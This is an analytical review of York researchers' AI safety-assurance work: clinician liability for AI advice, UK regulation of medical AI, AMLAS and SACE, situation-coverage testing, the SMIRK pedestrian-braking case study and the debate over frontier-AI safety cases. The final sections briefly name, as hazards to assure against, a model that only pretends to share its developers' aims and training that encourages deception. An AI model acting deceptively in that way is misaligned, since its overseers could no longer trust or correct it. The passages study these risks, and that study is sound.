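Clinicians who are part of a system may also be the easiest people to blame when it fails. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws heat away from a machine. Lawton, an intensive-care doctor who runs clinical AI at Bradford's hospitals, declares himself "a potential liability sink" in the paper's statement of interests. Habli is one of the paper's ten authors.

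They describe a common arrangement in which an AI system recommends a treatment and the clinician accepts or replaces it. For example, it might recommend insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make them doubt their own judgement. Yet NHS guidance leaves the final decision to the clinician and warns that they may be legally accountable for it.

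English law also makes it easier to sue the clinician than the software company. To win a product liability claim, a patient must prove that the product was defective, which is expensive and difficult with an opaque AI system. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also appears to exclude software sold without hardware. If hardware is included, the court considers whether the product was defective when it was supplied and disregards later updates. A negligence claim against the clinician requires less evidence.

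One objection is that the clinician's employer usually pays. The paper accepts this but replies that a court must first find the clinician at fault, and that clinicians involved in a serious error can suffer depression or worse. This is fair, but it narrows the claim, because NHS clinicians would bear the blame and distress more than the cost. The argument is also a prediction based on legal principles and an analogy with self-driving cars, and the paper doesn't describe a case in which a court held a clinician liable for following AI advice.

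Their proposed remedy is also incomplete. They would prefer an AI system to show the likely results of each treatment and leave the clinician and patient to choose. They concede that this might not remove the clinician's liability, although it would give the clinician more of a real decision. It would also lose some of the benefit where the system's recommendations are better than the clinician's.

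The idea has still spread well beyond York. In 2025 York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy published a white paper on the subject with the Bradford researchers and the MPS Foundation, the research arm of the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims. Its main warning, according to the University of York's summary, was that clinicians who distrust AI may switch it off. In June 2026 Medical Protection's *Widening gulf* (2026) cited the white paper when it called on the government to classify AI systems as products. Medical Protection has an obvious interest in making developers share the cost of claims. It also acknowledges that taxpayers would pay for claims against the NHS. The Law Commission is now reviewing product liability law, including how it applies to AI.

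### York and the regulation of medical AI

The NHS has come closest to adopting a York method for AI in a joint project between NHS Digital, the British Standards Institution and a human-factors consultancy. The project tested a draft of AMLAS, York's staged method for machine-learned components, in workshops with two manufacturers. The University of York's *Supporting technology adopters to assure the safety of the autonomous systems* reports that the team judged AMLAS fit for purpose in healthcare but recommended extra guidance for the sector. Shakir Laher, the NHS safety engineer who worked on the project, then began extending the method for clinicians and others who adopt the technology.

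The pilot was not an independent trial, because the AAIP supported it and Laher had studied under Habli at York. He thought the NHS might have arrived at a similar process by itself, but not as quickly.

York's part in more recent decisions is less visible. In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, set up a commission on healthcare AI. Its chair, Alastair Denniston of the University of Birmingham, also heads CERSI-AI, a national centre for research on regulating AI and digital health. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* lists 12 commissioners, none of them from York. The MHRA's list of organisations in the working groups doesn't include York either, but it gives only each member's main employer, so a member could have a second post at York.

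The commission published its recommendations in September 2026, and several match what York researchers had argued for. It proposed closely supervising new AI models at first and monitoring them for as long as they are used. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission also wanted contracts to divide responsibilities clearly between manufacturers and care providers, so that frontline staff would not carry "the full weight" after a product is introduced. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), a statement from England's health safety investigator, says the commission also recommended that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors.

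York may have helped shape these ideas, but the commission heard from more than 12,000 people, and doctors, lawyers and patient groups had raised similar concerns. Its recommendations are not yet rules. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) promised a formal government response later. On the same day, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, published guidance on liability when NHS staff use AI.

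## How do Hawkins, Alexander and their colleagues argue that an AI system is safe?

At York, Rob Alexander uses simulation to look for dangerous situations that an AI system's designers did not foresee. Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and others there have extended the safety case, first to single machine-learned components, then to whole autonomous systems and, in 2025, to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Engineers in Sweden have used the method for components to build a complete safety case, but in two experiments Alexander's way of measuring test coverage did little or no better than random testing.

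### Why AI is harder to argue about

Hawkins could trace a danger in his aircraft stores software to one routine, checkWOW(), and write requirements for it. A neural network that recognises pedestrians has no such routine. Its developers supply labelled images, and a training program adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network's outputs fit the labels.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a "semantic gap" between what people want from a machine-learning component and the requirements that engineers can write down and test. For example, nobody had to define a pedestrian when humans drove. Machine-learning developers often leave the definition implicit in their data, which is convenient but works badly for accidents, which are rare and so hardly appear in the data.

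A robot's surroundings can also make it unsafe. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015; this is Heather Hawkins, not Richard) imagine a delivery robot that mistakes the object on an ice-cream van's roof for a weapon and swerves through a garden fence. Another robot plans to stop on grass, doesn't account for the snow covering it, and slides towards a group of children. Testers could run every line of the robots' code without discovering either problem. They could also test every written requirement and miss the snow problem if no requirement mentioned snow.

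### Testing for situations nobody listed

Alexander first studied systems of systems, which are groups of independently run systems that can be dangerous together even when each works properly. In a 2006 paper, he, Kazakov and Kelly used simulation and machine learning to analyse the hazards of such groups.

*Safety Validation of Sense and Avoid Algorithms using Simulation and Evolutionary Search*, a 2014 paper by Xueyi Zou, Alexander and McDermid, describes simulations of several drones running algorithms to avoid each other. A set of parameters defined each encounter, and there were far too many possible encounters to try them all. The researchers therefore used evolutionary search, in which a computer runs a batch of encounters, keeps the most challenging, varies them and runs the new batch. This should find dangerous encounters sooner than picking them at random.

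Such a search may also turn up encounters too contrived to ever happen. In *Testing Method for Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution* (2016), Zou, Alexander and McDermid therefore gave the search two objectives, to find encounters that exposed a fault and that were likely in the real world. They also examined ACAS X, a new generation of airborne collision avoidance, in *On the Validation of a UAV Collision Avoidance System* (2016). A computer, rather than a person, generates the system's avoidance rules from a probabilistic model and a set of preferences, both of which engineers can check.

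Testers can search for failures and find them, yet still not know when they have tested enough. Situation coverage is meant to help them decide. They list the elements of the robot's world, such as terrain, weather, obstacles and other vehicles, and count how many have appeared in tests, alone or in combination. They can count coarsely, by noting that the test map contains a parked car, or finely, by checking that the robot overtook it. Coarse coverage is easy to achieve with bland tests that each include one new element, while fine coverage is harder because testers must predict what will happen during a run.

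Both counts depend on what Alexander and colleagues call a uniformity hypothesis, which holds that if testers treat two situations as the same, the robot will behave the same way in both, or at least fail in the same way. Testers who count "pedestrian at 30 metres" as one situation, for example, are assuming that the pedestrian's clothes make no difference. Alexander and colleagues want a theory to justify each such assumption, and they advise against relying on coverage alone. They note that testing by itself cannot support a claim that software fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours.

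They also predicted that experiments would show situation coverage to be a cost-effective way to find faults. The results so far are disappointing. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* compared situation coverage with random testing on a simple simulated car with planted faults, and found only a very slight advantage. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, made a similar comparison at a simulated road junction and found no advantage.

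Both experiments tested particular implementations. The title of the second also suggests that the random tests drew on a defined set of situations. In that case, listing the situations might help even if working through them systematically does not. In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) apply the idea to a drone in a mine and add real-time monitoring for safety violations.

### AMLAS on an emergency braking system

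AMLAS, York's method for machine-learned components, has six authors, including Hawkins and Habli but not McDermid. Developers fill in an argument pattern in GSN at the end of each of its six stages, and they can return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem. The method mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not keep learning in use.

The most complete public example is *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), by a Swedish team, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues. They built SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The team chose an easy setting, a rural road in clear daylight with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

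In the first stage, scoping, engineers work out which of the vehicle's safety requirements the learned component must meet. SMIRK had to brake if and only if it was about to hit a pedestrian. The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something else. Missing a pedestrian is more likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake, whereas the driver has almost no chance of counteracting ghost braking.

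The requirements stage turns these hazards into targets for the model. The network had to recognise at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. It also had to cope with differences in pose, size and appearance. The 93% figure came from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, although the team then checked that it suited SMIRK. Many other requirements came from an earlier pedestrian-detection study that Hawkins co-wrote. Ideally, engineers would derive each target from the risk it controls, so borrowing an illustrative figure suggests that they still find the semantic gap hard to close.

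At the data stage, AMLAS requires relevant, complete, balanced and accurate data. The team generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. It made separate sets for development, the developers' own tests and final verification, with different pedestrians in each. The development set had three adults in casual or business clothes, while a child and a road worker appeared only in the verification set.

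During the learning stage, the team trained a standard image-recognition network and found that it made false detections in 0.42% of images within 80 metres, four times the limit. SMIRK's design already included a filter for such cases, a second network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data, so SMIRK rejects the detection. With the filter, false detections fell to 0.012%.

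Engineers who had no part in developing the model carried out the verification stage, using 208,884 new images:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

SMIRK passed with the filter, but the number of images in which it missed a pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. The team's breakdown by type of pedestrian shows that the filter added 13 misses for the woman, 203 for the child and 2,546 for the road worker. The filter probably rejected the road worker so often because it was trained on people in casual and business clothes. The design of the scenarios implies that he appears in about a third of the close-range images. If so, SMIRK missed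 him in roughly 8% of the close-range images that show him, which is above the 7% limit that it met overall. Borg and colleagues checked children separately against the limits, but a separate check on the road worker would have revealed more.

In the deployment stage, developers put the model into the complete system and test the whole system. SMIRK's pedestrian scenarios had 2,430 possible combinations of position, speed, direction and appearance. The team chose 25 that together covered every pair of values, an idea close to situation coverage. SMIRK braked in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. In the other, the car slowed from about 40 km/h to 11 km/h before the collision. SMIRK avoided the road worker in all four scenarios where he appeared, and it never braked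 for a shape.

The finished safety case contains 34 items, from requirements to test logs, for one component in a very undemanding setting. Borg and colleagues warn that their simulated world contains only what someone has scripted, so the network had little training in ignoring things that aren't pedestrians. They also say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their work is good evidence that outsiders can follow AMLAS, but much weaker evidence that following it makes a car safer.

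### From the component to the whole system

AMLAS starts from the vehicle's safety requirements and assumes that they are correct. SACE, York's method for a whole autonomous system, is meant to establish them. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as an eight-stage, iterative method for systems that work in complex but known settings. Engineers derive the requirements by analysing the system in its environment. For SMIRK, they would need to analyse not only the camera but also the radar, the brakes, the driver and the other safety systems that SMIRK relies on to detect large animals. The railway paper adapts SACE's principles into SACRED, a method for systems that are still concepts, so that designers can judge whether an idea is feasible before investing heavily in it.

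Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, put these methods into a larger structure. McDermid is one of the seven authors. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the structure has four connected arguments:

- An ethics argument weighs safety against values such as fairness and human autonomy, and explains why the people affected should accept the trade-offs.
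- A system argument, which uses SACE, covers hazards and controls such as backup equipment, monitoring and human oversight.
- A model argument, which uses AMLAS, covers models trained for one purpose.
- A separate model argument covers general-purpose models, with evidence from capability tests, independent audits and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

The links between these arguments could be useful for a decision like how strict to make SMIRK's filter. The team could loosen the filter to recognise more road workers, but the car would also do more ghost braking. They would give the two error rates in the model argument and explain in the system argument what a driver could do about each error. In the ethics argument, they would have to justify moving risk from a worker on the road to the people in the car.

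The fourth argument is the least developed. Habli and colleagues use a distinction from a 2024 paper by McDermid between "downstream" safety, which concerns AI in a particular setting, and "upstream" safety, which concerns what a model can do wherever people use it. They argue that a model cannot cause harm by itself. Someone who gets instructions for making a biological weapon from a model, for example, still needs hostile intentions and the necessary materials to cause harm. They conclude that a safety argument should include the surrounding software and society. This is reasonable, but a general-purpose model has no single setting to analyse, and its developer cannot know everyone who will use it. For the technical argument, Habli and colleagues point mainly to early templates from other researchers.

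### Who has taken up the methods

SMIRK is the best evidence of independent use of AMLAS, although its team invited AMLAS's developers to run a workshop. Borg and colleagues also found industrial partners very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply legal liability, which may help explain why detailed public examples are scarce.

The clearest York connection in car standards is Simon Burton, who led work on ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification on AI safety in road vehicles published in 2024. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) discusses an earlier draft and says that the draft's scope made it important to argue safety in an assurance case. Many people contribute to such a document, so Burton's role does not show that its content came from York.

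Aviation bodies differed on assurance cases in 2022. The same paper cites NASA reports that favoured them for increasingly autonomous aircraft, but found no explicit mention of them in the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning. York's evidence from shipping is Nicholson's courses for the agencies that oversee the industry, which show teaching but not use. York's own programme supported the NHS trial of AMLAS. Outside York, the general idea of a safety case has spread further than AMLAS or SACE.

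### The dispute over frontier AI

Frontier AI developers took up safety cases largely without York's involvement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research topic in 2024, and by early 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included them in their voluntary safety frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces much of this work to two papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues. Both papers justify safety cases by citing their use in established safety-critical industries.

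Clymer and colleagues focus on whether a developer should deploy a model for a set period. They limit their analysis to a few dangers that could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Researchers at the institute built on this framework with a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

Feakins and colleagues object that testing a finished model is only part of a safety case. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it passed its final tests. In their view, AI developers should likewise explain what they left out of the training data and whether they considered the risks of a new design before building it. They also question the threshold for catastrophe, asking whether a model's pursuit of the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of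 dollars.

The engine comparison is limited because engineers choose most of an engine's properties, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Some of the most important evidence therefore has to come late. The other side has also moved towards York's position. Clymer and colleagues said their framework could be adapted to decisions about continuing training. In a later paper, Hilton and colleagues discuss development and ask whether current training encourages deception, although Feakins and colleagues find the discussion too brief. In a report quoted by Habli and colleagues, the institute says safety cases should cover "more than just the technical system".

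Some of the disagreement concerns notation. The institute's cyberattack template uses CAE, the main rival to GSN. Feakins and colleagues complain that the template places evidence directly under the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument between them. GSN also allows evidence directly under a goal if the goal is specific enough, so the weakness is the breadth of the claim, which would be just as hard to defend in GSN.

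Their alternative begins with two hazardous events: a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each, developers would record the controls used during development, at deployment and afterwards. In the weapons case, they cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the enormous training data, so they would train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further safeguards, and name someone to accept or reject the remaining risk.

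That last decision is difficult. British safety practice requires people to reduce a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that any chance of an existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite, and suggest that this rule eases the problem. It is hard to see how, because if the possible harm has no limit, no effort to reduce the risk is disproportionate, and the rule would never permit deployment.

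Other critics doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that writing them has bad "epistemic effects", meaning that it distorts how researchers think, and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence. His argument resembles Leveson's warning about confirmation bias and the concern at York about probative blindness. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. They say Greenblatt's criticism applies to "paper safety", their term for a case that merely approves a decision already made. But a company under pressure to release a model could produce paper safety at every stage. The worked example from Feakins and colleagues cannot show whether York's approach would prevent this, because its evidence comes from published research rather than one model's development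 records.
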